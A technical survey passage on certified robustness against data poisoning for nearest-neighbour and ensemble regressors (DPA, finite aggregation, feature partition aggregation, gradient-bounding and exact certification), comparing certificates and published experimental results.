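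Scaling the features raises the same problem. Floor area in square metres and number of bathrooms are on different scales, so users commonly rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 over the training data. If floor areas run from 50 to 250 square metres, houses of 100 and 150 square metres are 0.25 apart after rescaling. If an attacker inserts a record with a floor area of 10,050 square metres, they are only 0.005 apart, and floor area hardly affects which houses count as neighbours. One record can therefore change the neighbours of every house, so the claim that one change affects only one vote is false. The scale has to be fixed before the untrusted data come in. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled their features this way and acknowledge that it implicitly restricts inserted records to the original range.

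An attacker might also have poisoned a pre-trained network, so Jia and colleagues used a hand-designed description of the edges in each image. When they used the pre-trained image model CLIP instead, the certified accuracy of kNN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0%. Good features bring similar examples together, so more of the neighbours share a label. But the 43.0% gain holds only if nobody tampered with the 400 million image and caption pairs used to train CLIP.

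### Exact answers by systematic testing

When certification fails, the prediction may be fragile or the proof may be too weak. Li and colleagues try to determine which. They assume that the dataset already contains up to n inserted examples and ask whether the prediction would be the same without them. In principle, one can check this by removing every possible set of up to n examples, retuning k each time and comparing the predictions. For the Iris flower dataset, with 135 training examples, there are already about 410,000 such sets when n = 3.

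The method starts with a quick check that avoids retuning. For each candidate k, it takes the k + n nearest neighbours and removes n votes for the winning label. If the same label still wins for every candidate, the method certifies the prediction. Otherwise, it searches for a set of examples whose removal changes the answer, skipping sets that would remove too few votes from the neighbourhood to change it. Finding such a set proves the prediction fragile.

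On Iris with n = 2, trying every set took an average of 3,086 seconds per prediction and showed that 14 of the 15 test predictions were robust and one was not. The new method gave the same results in 5 seconds per prediction. The results on larger datasets, also from 2023, are below, next to the share that Jia and colleagues' formula could certify.

| Dataset | n | Certified by Jia and colleagues' formula | Certified by Li and colleagues | Proved fragile | Undecided |
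|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 0% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Letter | 190 | 0% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0% |
| MNIST | 180 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 10.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older formula, which also allows for an attacker who altered or deleted genuine examples. Even so, it shows that a certificate can fail either because the proof is weak or because the prediction is fragile. On Digits, most failures came from a weak proof. On CIFAR-10, an earlier certifier had left 64% of predictions undecided, and the search showed that all of these were fragile. On Letter, a dataset of printed capitals, nearly every prediction could have resulted from poison making up 1% of the training data.

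Li and colleagues tested only classification, but the quick check carries over to medians. Let V′ be the number of values within the limit among the k + n nearest neighbours. Removing any n examples leaves at least V′ − n of them among the new k nearest, so the median stays within the limit if

V′ − n ≥ ⌈k/2⌉

for every candidate k. Unlike the classification version, this does not require all the candidates to give the same prediction, only that each prediction is within the tolerance. Because the attacker only inserted examples, k = 1 no longer rules out a certificate. It passes if the n + 1 nearest sales are all within the limit.

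### How much error poisoning makes unavoidable

A certificate describes one prediction on one dataset, whereas research on error rates concerns how accurate any method can be as the dataset grows, given assumptions about the data. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, study kernel regression, a relative of rNN that takes a weighted average of the labels within a radius h. Their attacker can replace up to q of the N training labels with any numbers but cannot change the examples' features. They assume that the true function changes at a limited rate, that no part of the feature space is nearly empty of data, and that extreme noise is rare.

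With d features, they prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case error, over all inputs, that shrinks faster than

(q/N)^(1/(d+1)) + N^(−1/(d+2)),

up to a constant factor. The second term is the price of learning from limited data, and the first is the price of the attack. They also give a method that matches this limit apart from logarithmic factors. It replaces the local average with a Huber estimate, which treats small deviations as an average does and large ones as a median does. They reject the plain local median because, when the noise is lopsided, it does not converge to the average that they want to estimate. For house prices, which are often skewed, that may be no defect, since a user may well prefer the typical price to the average one.

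The theory also suggests how large a neighbourhood should be. The radius h that minimises the worst-case error is of the order of the larger of (q/N)^(1/(d+1)) and N^(−1/(d+2)), and the neighbourhood holds about N·h^d examples. With 100,000 examples, two features and no poisoning, and ignoring constants, h is about 0.056 and the neighbourhood holds about 316 examples. With 100 poisoned labels, h grows to 0.1 and the neighbourhood to about 1,000 examples. An attacker who puts all 100 in one neighbourhood then controls a tenth of its labels instead of nearly a third. Robustness therefore requires more neighbours here too, and the extra smoothing is part of the unavoidable error.

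The attack term is much harder to reduce when there are more features. Halving it means cutting the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 8 with two features and 1,024 with nine.

Zhao and Wan find that the attacker does best by concentrating the poison in a small region, where poisoned labels can outnumber genuine ones even if they are a tiny share of the whole dataset. Voting among neighbours cannot correct this. Their remedy makes the smallest change to the fitted function that stops it from varying faster than the assumed rate anywhere, which in effect fills in the corrupted region from its surroundings. This brings the average squared error close to the theoretical limit for any q. The remedy works only if the true function is that smooth, which the median certificates do not assume.

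More recently, Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, proved a lower bound of this kind for functions with a smoothness condition on their second derivative. They also showed that smoothing splines, a classical way of fitting a smooth curve, withstand poisoning if suitably tuned. But if the attacker corrupts a constant fraction of the data, no method can guarantee that its error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. A median certificate can still hold then, because it only keeps the prediction within a fixed tolerance. For example, if k is half the dataset and every neighbour is within the limit, R stays near a quarter of the dataset at any size.

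## Ensembles whose members share no data

Nearest neighbours are easy to certify because each training example has a single vote, but other models are often more accurate. An ensemble can use any kind of model, because its votes are the outputs of several submodels. But one poisoned example could corrupt many submodels at once. The simplest way to prevent this is to train the submodels on non-overlapping parts of the data.

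### Splitting the training examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) builds such an ensemble for classifiers. It assigns each training example to one of T blocks with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any record into a whole number. For images, DPA adds up the pixel values, divides by T and uses the remainder as the block number. It then trains one classifier on each block, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes.

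Inserting or deleting an example changes one block and therefore at most one vote. As with nearest neighbours, R is about half the vote gap between the two leading classes, so R is 3 when the vote is 9 to 2.

An altered example can affect two blocks, so R = 3 covers only one altered example, whereas nearest neighbours with the same votes withstand three. If attackers can change only the labels, assigning examples to blocks without using their labels keeps each example in its block, so a changed label can affect only one vote. Levine and Feizi do this in a second version of their method, in which every submodel can also learn from all the images without their labels.

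Their 2020 results for the main version show the effect of the number of blocks. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Blocks | Images per block | Accuracy of one submodel | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
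| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

R cannot exceed half the number of submodels, so certifying against a large attack requires many blocks, each with little data. On MNIST, 3,000 weak submodels gave a somewhat better certificate than 1,200 stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn, extra blocks lowered both accuracy and robustness. The version for changed labels did much better on this dataset. With 1,000 blocks, its accuracy was 89.0%, and its predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

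This trade-off may be hard to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learner needs n examples to learn a task, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. An ensemble with n examples per block has N/n votes, and an attacker has to corrupt up to half of them. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

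### From a majority to a median

Hammoudeh and Lowd turn this classifier into a regressor by training a regressor on each block and predicting the median output. They call the result partitioned certified regression.

Suppose 11 submodels, each trained on its own block of past sales, estimate the price of a house, and nine of the estimates are at or below the user's limit. An attacker inserts a false sale at a billion dollars. It lands in one block, and that submodel may now predict anything. The other ten submodels' data and predictions don't change. This counts as swapping one vote, so the counting rule for swaps gives R = 9 − 6 = 3. The more generous rule for insertions and deletions doesn't apply, because the false record corrupts an existing vote instead of adding a new one. With two classes and an odd number of submodels, the classification formula gives the same R.

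Weak submodels affect regression differently from classification. On MNIST with 3,000 blocks, a typical submodel was right only half the time, but the ensemble was right on 93% of the images because the wrong votes were scattered over nine other digits. If they scatter evenly, the winner has 50% of the votes and the runner-up about 6%, so R is about 22% of T. In regression, a wrong vote can only be too high or too low. If half the submodels are within tolerance and the rest are split evenly between too high and too low, three quarters of the votes satisfy each limit, and R is about 25% of T. But if all the rest are too high, only half the votes satisfy the upper limit, so no robustness can be certified.

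Small blocks make such a shared bias more likely. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes large weights in a linear model, which tends to pull predictions towards the average when data are scarce. Every submodel may then undervalue an expensive house, and the median doesn't correct an error they all make.

Even without bias, extra blocks bring diminishing returns. In the bell-curve example with 101 submodels and a tolerance of one standard deviation, R was about 34. Doubling the number of blocks to about 203 halves the data in each, which typically increases the spread of the votes by a factor of √2. R then rises to about 52 instead of doubling to 68.

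### Keeping the other votes unchanged

The certificate depends on the other ten submodels staying exactly as they were, which requires some care in assigning and processing the data.

Suppose the user keeps 1,100 sales in a list and cuts it into 11 blocks of 100. If an attacker inserts a record at the top, every later record moves down by one and the last record of each block moves into the next, so a single insertion changes all 11 blocks. To avoid this, the rule must assign each example using only the example itself, not its position, the size of the dataset or anything else about the other examples. Levine and Feizi relax this only when the attacker can change nothing but labels. In that case they sort the images and deal them out in turn, since changing a label can't affect the order.

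The rule doesn't have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can choose which blocks to poison, but the certificate already assumes the worst choice. Even a million false records in one block affect only one vote.

Data can also leak between blocks during preprocessing. Levine and Feizi adapted some published training code that rescaled images using constants calculated from the whole training set, even when it trained a model on only a small part of that set. One poisoned image could have influenced every submodel, so they recalculated the constants for each block.

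Training must also be deterministic, meaning that the same block always produces the same submodel. Neural network training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on an unchanged block could give different predictions, and a vote could change without any attack on its block. Levine and Feizi prevent this by sorting the examples in each block before training and fixing the random seed. They use a different seed for each block because this made the submodels' errors less alike and the ensemble more accurate.

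### When one change is not enough

These certificates work for any kind of submodel because they assume that one change to a submodel's data can change its output arbitrarily, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the unit-cost assumption. This assumption is often too pessimistic. If a submodel has learned from 1,000 sales and predicts a price well below the limit, deleting one sale will probably not push the prediction above the limit.

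Insertions are more dangerous. For given features, a ridge regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the training prices, so one false sale of an identical house can raise the prediction past any limit if its price is high enough. The unit-cost assumption is therefore true for this kind of submodel.

When a submodel can withstand some changes to its block, the weighted form of partitioned certified regression applies the weighted counting rule. It weights each submodel by the smallest number of changes to its block that pushes its prediction past the limit. In the example with nine of 11 submodels within the limit, the attacker has to push four of the nine past it. If each of the nine takes two changes, the attacker needs eight, so R is 7 instead of 3. But if four of the nine take only one change each, R is still 3, however robust the other five are.

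Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that raising every cost to 2 is about as good as doubling the number of submodels. Doubling the number would halve each submodel's data, whereas a cost of 2 requires only that each submodel's prediction stay within the limit when any one example is removed from its data.

For a block of 1,000 sales, the proof requires training one model on all the sales and another 1,000 models that each leave out one sale. If all 1,001 predictions are at or below the limit, no single deletion can push the prediction above it, so at least two deletions are needed. Proving that at least three are needed also requires leaving out every pair of sales, which takes about half a million models. Proving that at least four are needed takes about 167 million. In general, proving that at least r deletions are needed for a block of n examples takes on the order of n^(r−1) models.

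Hammoudeh and Lowd stop at 2 in their experiments. This takes one extra model per training example across the whole ensemble, each trained on a single block. The user trains these models once but has to check their outputs for every new prediction. The number of checks grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, as does the work of finding nearest neighbours.

This method covers only deletions, because the training set has a finite number of examples to delete, while an attacker could insert endlessly many different ones. It can still help against an attacker who only inserts. If the training data already contain up to R inserted examples, deleting them would restore the clean data, so the certificate proves that the prediction of a model trained on the clean data would also have stayed within the limit. But the certificate doesn't cover examples inserted later, or an attacker who both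 inserts and deletes.

### Bounding the training process

More computation might be acceptable if one proof could cover many attacks, without retraining for each. *Abstract Gradient Training* tries to provide such a proof for neural networks. It follows each weight through training and calculates an interval containing every value the weight could take under any allowed attack.

At each step of training a network, every example in the current batch contributes a gradient, which is the direction and amount to move a weight to increase that example's error most quickly. The weight then moves in the opposite direction to the average gradient. Suppose five examples have gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some weight, which average 3. If an attacker deletes one example, the average of the other four must be between 2.5 and 3.5.

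If the attacker can replace an example with anything, the new gradient can be any size, so the average has no bound. *Abstract Gradient Training* therefore changes the training procedure by clipping every gradient to a fixed range. If the range is −6 to 6, replacing one of the five examples gives an average between 0.8 and 4.

The calculation repeats for every weight at every step. The intervals widen because later gradients depend on weights that are already uncertain. The final intervals determine an interval for any prediction, and the prediction is safe if the upper end of that interval is at most ξ.

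This certifies regression without votes or a median, and the user can choose ξ afterwards. Its certificates are weaker for multi-class problems than for regression, the reverse of the usual order of difficulty, because the gradient of the squared error is easy to bound and that of the loss normally used for multi-class networks is not. In one regression test, which predicted a car's steering angle from camera images, the bounds on the mean squared error widened as the attacker could alter more training labels. How quickly they widened depended strongly on how far each label could move.

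The same bounds could be used to find how many changes to its block each member of an ensemble is guaranteed to withstand. The user would calculate the interval for the member's prediction under an attack of one change, then two, and so on, until the interval crossed the limit. *Abstract Gradient Training* calls the two approaches complementary and suggests combining them.

One obstacle is that the calculation assumes every example keeps its place in training. In a sorted block, an inserted example shifts all the later ones, and some of them end up in different batches. The user could avoid this by training on the whole block at every step.

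A more serious obstacle is that the bounds are often too wide to be useful unless batches are large or training is short, and the blocks in an ensemble are small by design. On MNIST with changed labels, DPA gave stronger certificates than *Abstract Gradient Training* in every comparison. However, DPA took about 20 hours to train 3,000 submodels, while *Abstract Gradient Training* took a few seconds.

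The bounds are wide partly because the calculation lets the attacker choose the worst examples separately for each weight, while a real attack has to use the same examples for all of them. In a small classification problem with 128 training examples and one changed label, the intervals for the model's ten weights had a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation reduced this to 15.3, but it took 54 minutes instead of 2 seconds.

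*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact approach to the whole process, from the training data to the test predictions, by writing it as a single optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example marks whether the attacker has altered it, and equations reproduce every step of training. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while calculating an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. The answer is exact if the worst attack found reaches that limit, and the limit is still a valid certificate if time runs out first.

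So far this works only at a small scale. Sosnin and colleagues tested it on linear models with at most 320 training examples. On a classification problem with 100 examples, the solver reached an exact answer within an hour only for attacks on five or fewer labels. For regression, they used data on 320 people with diabetes and let the attacker change 50 of the labels by up to 0.5 each. The solver found the attack that kept the training error highest. This experiment didn't certify any individual predictions, but one could use the same equations to find the attack that most raises one patient's prediction. Regression is again the easier case, because their classification loss requires extra yes-or-no variables that the squared error doesn't.

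A dataset of 320 examples is small, but it is a realistic size for one block of an ensemble. In Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, older methods that bound training, including *Abstract Gradient Training*, gave only trivial guarantees, so the exact method is the more promising source of costs for small linear submodels. It would take a lot of computation, though, because the costs depend on the input and the limit. Certifying one prediction by 101 submodels against an upper and a lower limit could take 202 solver runs, and more if the solver has to try several attack sizes.

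Both methods still need a way to handle a single false sale at an enormous price. *Abstract Gradient Training* clips gradients, and Sosnin and colleagues require false records to lie within a fixed range. Proving that a submodel withstands insertions requires either a learner that limits each record's influence or a threat model that limits what a record can contain.

### Nearest neighbours as submodels

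Hammoudeh and Lowd show that an ensemble of nearest-neighbour regressors that each predict a median has only about half the expected R of a single such regressor trained on all the data. These regressors are therefore not ideal submodels, even though each limits the influence of any one record and an attacker must make at least R + 1 changes to its training data to break its guarantee.

Suppose a single model uses 1,001 neighbours and all of them are within the limit, so R = 1,001 − 501 = 500. If the data is instead divided at random among 11 submodels, each has an eleventh of the data and uses 91 neighbours to cover about the same area. If all its neighbours are within the limit, a submodel withstands 91 − 46 = 45 changes, so moving its prediction outside the limit takes 46. The attacker needs to do this to six of the 11 submodels, which takes 6 × 46 = 276 changes, so R = 275.

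An attacker against the ensemble needs to corrupt only half the neighbours in half the submodels, or about a quarter of the total, whereas the single model fails only after half of all its neighbours have changed. Similarly, in an election with districts, a party can take a majority of seats with about a quarter of all votes by winning just over half the votes in just over half the districts.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's general estimate starts from a single model with certified robustness R and divides it evenly among T submodels, for odd T. Even if every submodel is within the limit, the ensemble's expected robustness is only about

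((T + 1)/2) × (R/T) − 1 = R/2 + R/(2T) − 1.

This approaches R/2 as R and T grow. The estimate assumes that R changes to the training data are enough to break a submodel's guarantee, although it takes R + 1. The difference is small when each submodel has many neighbours, but it matters when they have very few. In the example, 143 submodels with seven neighbours each would give R = 287, not much more than half of 500. With 1,001 submodels that each use a single neighbour, R would be 500 again, because the ensemble is then one large vote. Splitting the data is therefore more useful for models that have no good certificate of their own.

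### Splitting the features

Splitting the examples gives no protection against test-time attacks, because all the submodels receive the same altered input. It also fails when the attacker controls one feature of every record. In a network of sensors, for example, an attacker who takes over one sensor can falsify its readings throughout the training data, so every block contains poisoned data.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the columns of the data table, instead of the rows, among the submodels. In this method, feature partition aggregation, every submodel trains on all the records and their labels but uses only its own group of features. Since the groups don't overlap, changing a feature affects at most one vote.

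This is true whether the attacker changes the feature in the training data, in the test input or in both. The certificate therefore covers poisoning, test-time and backdoor attacks on a limited number of features. A backdoor attack combines the other two by training the model to respond to a hidden trigger and then adding that trigger to a test input. R counts features, not individual values, so a sensor that gives false readings in every training record and in the test input counts once.

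The main certificate assumes that the labels are correct. Every submodel learns from all of them, so one false price could affect every vote. The method limits the effect of a false sensor but not of a false price, whereas DPA does the reverse.

To make a regressor, Hammoudeh and Lowd again take the median of the submodels' outputs and apply the counting rule for swaps.

Splitting the features prevents any submodel from combining information from different groups. If one submodel is given a house's floor area and another its neighbourhood, neither can learn that extra space costs more in an expensive area. The method therefore works best when many features carry similar information. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd give each submodel pixels spread evenly across the picture, since adjacent pixels are often alike. For tables, they found no method consistently better than dividing the columns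 at random into groups of equal size.

They compared feature partition aggregation with randomized ablation, an earlier defence against test-time attacks on a few features. Randomized ablation trains one model to work with incomplete inputs. To make a prediction, it creates up to 100,000 copies of the input, keeps a few randomly chosen features in each, masks the rest and takes a vote among the model's predictions for the copies. An altered feature can affect only the predictions for copies that keep it. Taking the median of the predictions instead of a vote turns this method into a regressor too. Because it uses a random sample of copies, its guarantee holds only with high probability, whereas the guarantee from feature partition aggregation holds with certainty.

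The 2023 experiments used two regression datasets, Weather (ground temperature, with a tolerance of 3 °C) and Ames (house prices, with a tolerance of 15%). In the table, median R is the number of features that can be altered while at least half the test predictions stay within tolerance, and accuracy is the share within tolerance without an attack.

| Dataset | Method | Median R | Accuracy | Time per certificate |
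|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Feature partition aggregation | 4 | 76.1% | 0.1 ms |
| Weather | Randomized ablation | 1 | 75.2% | 310 ms |
| Ames | Feature partition aggregation | 3 | 65.5% | 0.35 ms |
| Ames | Randomized ablation | 1 | 67.2% | 380 ms |

When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned feature partition aggregation to a median R of only 1, its accuracy rose to 85.3% on Weather and 84.6% on Ames. The comparison with randomized ablation is not quite even, because they used decision trees for feature partition aggregation and linear models for randomized ablation, whose masking generally rules out trees. But even with linear submodels, feature partition aggregation had a higher median R and higher accuracy.

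R differs largely because of how many votes each feature can affect. The Weather data have 128 features, and randomized ablation kept 45 of them in each copy. One altered feature therefore appears in 35% of the copies, and at least one of two altered features appears in 58%. An attacker who controls two features controls a majority of the votes, so R cannot exceed 1 at this setting. Feature partition aggregation used 21 submodels, and each feature affects only one of them, so R can be as high as 10, but each submodel must predict from only about six features.

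Feature partition aggregation had a smaller advantage on images. With a run-off between the two leading classes, its predictions for half the test images withstood changes to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for randomized ablation. Without the run-off, its figures fell to 11 and 9, so it did worse than randomized ablation on MNIST. Regression cannot benefit from a run-off, but feature partition aggregation had a larger lead there without one.

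Anyone applying such a certificate to a table needs to check what counts as a feature. Software often stores a category, such as a neighbourhood, as a set of yes-or-no columns. Moving a house from one neighbourhood to another then changes two columns, and if different submodels use those columns, one false entry can change two votes. Giving all the columns for a category to the same submodel avoids this.

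## Ensembles with shared training data, and how the poisoning certificates compare in tests

In a disjoint ensemble, each training example influences one submodel, so changing one example can corrupt only one vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) showed that the certificate can be stronger if each block trains several submodels, even though one poisoned example can then corrupt several votes.

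Finite aggregation has two settings, q and d. A hash function splits the data into q × d small blocks, and a second fixed rule sends each block to d of the q × d submodels, so that every submodel receives d blocks. Each submodel therefore learns from 1/q of the data, as in a disjoint ensemble of q submodels. With q = 9 and d = 3, there are 27 blocks and 27 submodels, and each submodel learns from three blocks, or a ninth of the data. With d = 1, the method is the same as deep partition aggregation (DPA).

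The gain from sharing comes from knowing which votes a change can reach, since one changed example reaches the same share of the votes either way, 3 of 27 or 1 of 9. If nine disjoint submodels predict a house price and six of the predictions are at or below the limit, then R = 6 − 5 = 1. If the same two thirds of the 27 submodels, or 18, predict at or below the limit, the median stays there as long as 14 of them do, so the attacker has to push five predictions above the limit.

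These submodels can be arranged in a circle, with block 1 used to train submodels 1, 2 and 3, block 2 used to train 2, 3 and 4, and so on. If every third submodel is already above the limit, each block reaches two of the 18 that are still within it. Changing two blocks then pushes at most four more above the limit, so R = 2. If the nine high predictions are side by side instead, changing two blocks can reach six of the 18, and R is 1 again. In a disjoint ensemble, the attacker can always pick a submodel that is still within the limit. When submodels share data, each change affects a fixed group of them, and it helps the attacker less if some of that group are already above the limit.

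### What sharing gained for classifiers

For classification, Wang, Levine and Feizi score each block by how much corrupting it could shrink the gap between the winning label and a rival. Each submodel trained on the block adds 2 to the score if it votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third label and 0 if it already votes for the rival. After e changes, the gap has shrunk by at most the sum of the e largest scores. The prediction is safe if this sum is at most the gap, or at most the gap minus 1 when a tie goes to the rival. DPA's certificate in effect gives every block the maximum score.

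The table shows the largest improvements that Wang and colleagues found on each of three image datasets in 2022, all with d = 32. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photographs.

| Dataset | q | Changes to the training data | Certified accuracy, DPA | Certified accuracy, shared blocks | Submodels with shared blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% | 38,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 1,600 |
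| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.2% | 35.0% | 3,200 |

Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, because each submodel still learned from the same amount of data. These gains of three to five percentage points required training 32 times as many neural networks. Smaller values of d gave smaller gains and sometimes slight losses.

If d grows without limit and the assignment is random, each example enters each submodel's training data independently with probability 1/q, which is a form of bagging. Nobody can train that many submodels, so earlier certificates for bagging estimate the vote from a random sample of them and hold only with high probability. The chance that at least one certificate is false grows as a service makes more predictions. Finite aggregation trains a fixed set of submodels, so its certificates hold with certainty.

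Shared blocks also allow a joint guarantee for several predictions. One can find how many predictions could fail together after one change by counting, for each block, the predictions that corrupting it could break. On CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint submodels, Wang and colleagues could certify 67.9% of predictions separately against one change, while the joint guarantee was that at least 68.8% would stay correct whichever change the attacker made. The same method would work for medians, because it requires only the list of submodels trained on each block. For larger attacks, the number of block combinations quickly becomes too large to check.

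### Finding the cheapest attack

Hammoudeh and Lowd turn finite aggregation into a regressor by training regressors on the shared blocks and predicting the median of their outputs. They call this overlapping certified regression. Under the unit-cost assumption, a change to a block can move the output of every submodel trained on that block to any number.

With T submodels, of which V are at or below the threshold, the attacker has to push V − ⌈T/2⌉ + 1 of those V above it. Let M be the fewest changes that reach that many. Then

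R = M − 1.

Three submodels, A, B and C, predict prices of $250,000, $260,000 and $270,000, and the limit is $286,000. If they shared no data, R would be 3 − 2 = 1. If instead block 1 trains both A and B, and block 2 trains C, one false sale in block 1 can raise the predictions of A and B to a billion dollars each, and the median with them. That single change affects both of the submodels the attacker needs, so M = 1 and R = 0.

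Finding M is a covering problem, like choosing the fewest radio masts that reach a given number of towns. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since an ensemble with q = 25 and d = 17 has 425 blocks and about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to choose 13 of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the problem is NP-hard when the assignment of blocks to submodels can be arbitrary, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The difficulty comes from sharing the data, not from regression, since finding the exact R for a two-class ensemble with shared blocks is equally hard.

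A certificate needs only a provable lower bound on M, which can be found by adapting the block scores above. For each block, count the submodels trained on it that are within the limit, then add the largest counts until they reach the target. The number of counts needed is the bound. This may count a submodel twice, which only makes the bound more cautious. If all 425 submodels are within the limit, the attacker has to reach 213, and no change reaches more than 17, so M is at least 13 and R at least 12. A disjoint ensemble of 25 submodels that are all within the limit also has R = 12. Improving on that requires showing that the best groups overlap.

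A greedy search repeatedly picks the block that reaches the most submodels not yet reached. The result is an actual attack, so it gives an upper bound on M, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. By a general theorem about greedy covering, the number of changes in this attack is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the minimum, which is a factor of 3.44 for d = 17. If the greedy search finds an attack with 15 changes, the theorem proves only that M is at least 5. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that dividing by this factor usually cancels the benefit of sharing.

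They used an integer program instead. It has a whole-number variable for the changes made to each block and a yes-or-no variable for each submodel within the limit. A submodel can count as pushed over only if its blocks have received enough changes, and the solver minimises the total number of changes. If the solver runs out of time, it still has a proven lower bound on M, which gives a valid but weaker certificate.

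### An error of one

When every cost is 1, the integer program that Hammoudeh and Lowd printed has a different target. It finds the fewest changes that reach V − ⌈T/2⌉ submodels and uses that number as R. This makes no difference for disjoint blocks, because reaching each additional submodel takes exactly one more change. But for A, B and C, the target is one submodel, which one change can reach, so the program gives R = 1 even though one change can break the prediction.

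The printed version can be too high by at most one, since one more change is always enough to reach one more submodel. It is correct whenever reaching the extra submodel requires another change.

For weighted costs, the same program has the correct target and subtracts one, provided that at least one submodel has a cost above 1. According to the supplement, the weighted bound is in rare cases one lower than the unit-cost bound because the weighted version has slack. The example of A, B and C suggests instead that the unit-cost bound is too high. Hammoudeh's dissertation reprints the program unchanged.

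The published results fit this explanation. Weighting should never lower a certificate, because every cost is at least 1. But on the Austin house-price dataset, with q = 51, the unit-cost version certified 35.3% of predictions at R = 10 and the weighted version only 31.8%. Certified accuracy was falling by about four percentage points with each further change, so an error of one in R would explain most or all of the gap. Solver time limits may also have contributed. Until someone recomputes the unit-cost figures for shared blocks, it is safest to read each as applying to an attack with one fewer change. This hardly matters for attacks of 50 or 500 changes, but a certificate reported at R = 1 may hold only at R = 0.

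### Weighted costs with shared blocks

In the weighted form, a change to a shared block counts towards the number of changes needed for every submodel trained on that block. If A and B each need two changes, two false sales in block 1 push both over the threshold, so M = 2 and R = 1. In a disjoint ensemble, the attacker would need four changes, two for A and two for B.

The covering problem becomes harder to approximate. The best general guarantee that Hammoudeh and Lowd could find would divide the result by more than 300 for an ensemble of 425 submodels, so it would certify almost nothing. They relied on the solver here as well. It tended either to finish almost at once or to reach its 20-minute limit, which it did more often with weighted costs.

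Training is slow too. On one processor core, the 25 disjoint submodels for the Ames house prices took about a minute to train, and the leave-one-out models needed for the weighted costs took about an hour and a half. Sharing with d = 17 multiplies both times by about 17, which brings the weighted version to roughly 25 hours. The models can all train in parallel.

### Six datasets

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the methods in 2022 on five regression datasets and one with two classes. They used either ridge regression or XGBoost for the submodels. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The last two columns give the accuracy within the tolerance, without an attack, of one ordinary model trained on all the data and of nearest neighbours with a median.

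| Dataset | Prediction | Training examples | Tolerance | Submodels | Ordinary model | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | House price | 2,600 | 15% | XGBoost | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Austin | House price | 12,000 | 15% | XGBoost | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Diamonds | Price | 48,000 | 15% | Ridge | 73.6% | 15.7% |
| Weather | Ground temperature | 308,000 | 3 °C | Ridge | 85.9% | 23.8% |
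| Life | Life expectancy | 2,600 | 3 years | XGBoost | 92.7% | 34.6% |
| Spambase | Spam or not | 4,100 | None | Ridge | 87.5% | 64.0% |

Each experiment had at least ten trials, with at least 100 random test points per trial. Results typically varied by three to six percentage points between trials, so small differences between methods mean little. The intervals were centred on the true values.

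For each dataset they tried three values of q and reported results at five attack sizes. The shared ensembles used d between 5 and 17. The next table gives certified accuracy at the largest q and the middle attack size.

| Dataset | q | R | Disjoint | Shared | Disjoint, weighted | Shared, weighted | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 251 | 40 | 37.1% | 42.5% | 37.1% | 45.3% | 48.5% |
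| Austin | 701 | 80 | 25.3% | 24.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 32.9% |
| Diamonds | 1,001 | 300 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Weather | 3,001 | 1,200 | 25.7% | 25.8% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 21.9% |
| Life | 201 | 60 | 23.3% | 24.6% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 23.4% |
| Spambase | 301 | 90 | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 53.7% | 61.7% |

The two weighted columns cover only deletions, because their costs come from leave-one-out models, while the other three cover both insertions and deletions. The headline result, that half of all predictions on Ames and Life withstand changes to 1% of the training data, comes from the shared, weighted ensemble, so it holds only for deletions. The unweighted shared ensemble came close to this against both insertions and deletions. On Life, it certified 49.0% of predictions at R = 30, slightly over 1% of the data, compared with 52.9% for the weighted version.

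### Where the weighted costs helped

For ridge regression, raising costs from 1 to 2 often made a large difference. With 51 disjoint submodels on Weather, a unit-cost certificate can't exceed R = 25 even if every submodel is within the tolerance, but the weighted certificate covered 76.8% of predictions at R = 50.

The trees gained less. On Austin, weighting didn't improve the disjoint ensemble at any attack size in the published results. Removing one sale from a small block can change where a tree splits the data, but it usually shifts a ridge regression only slightly.

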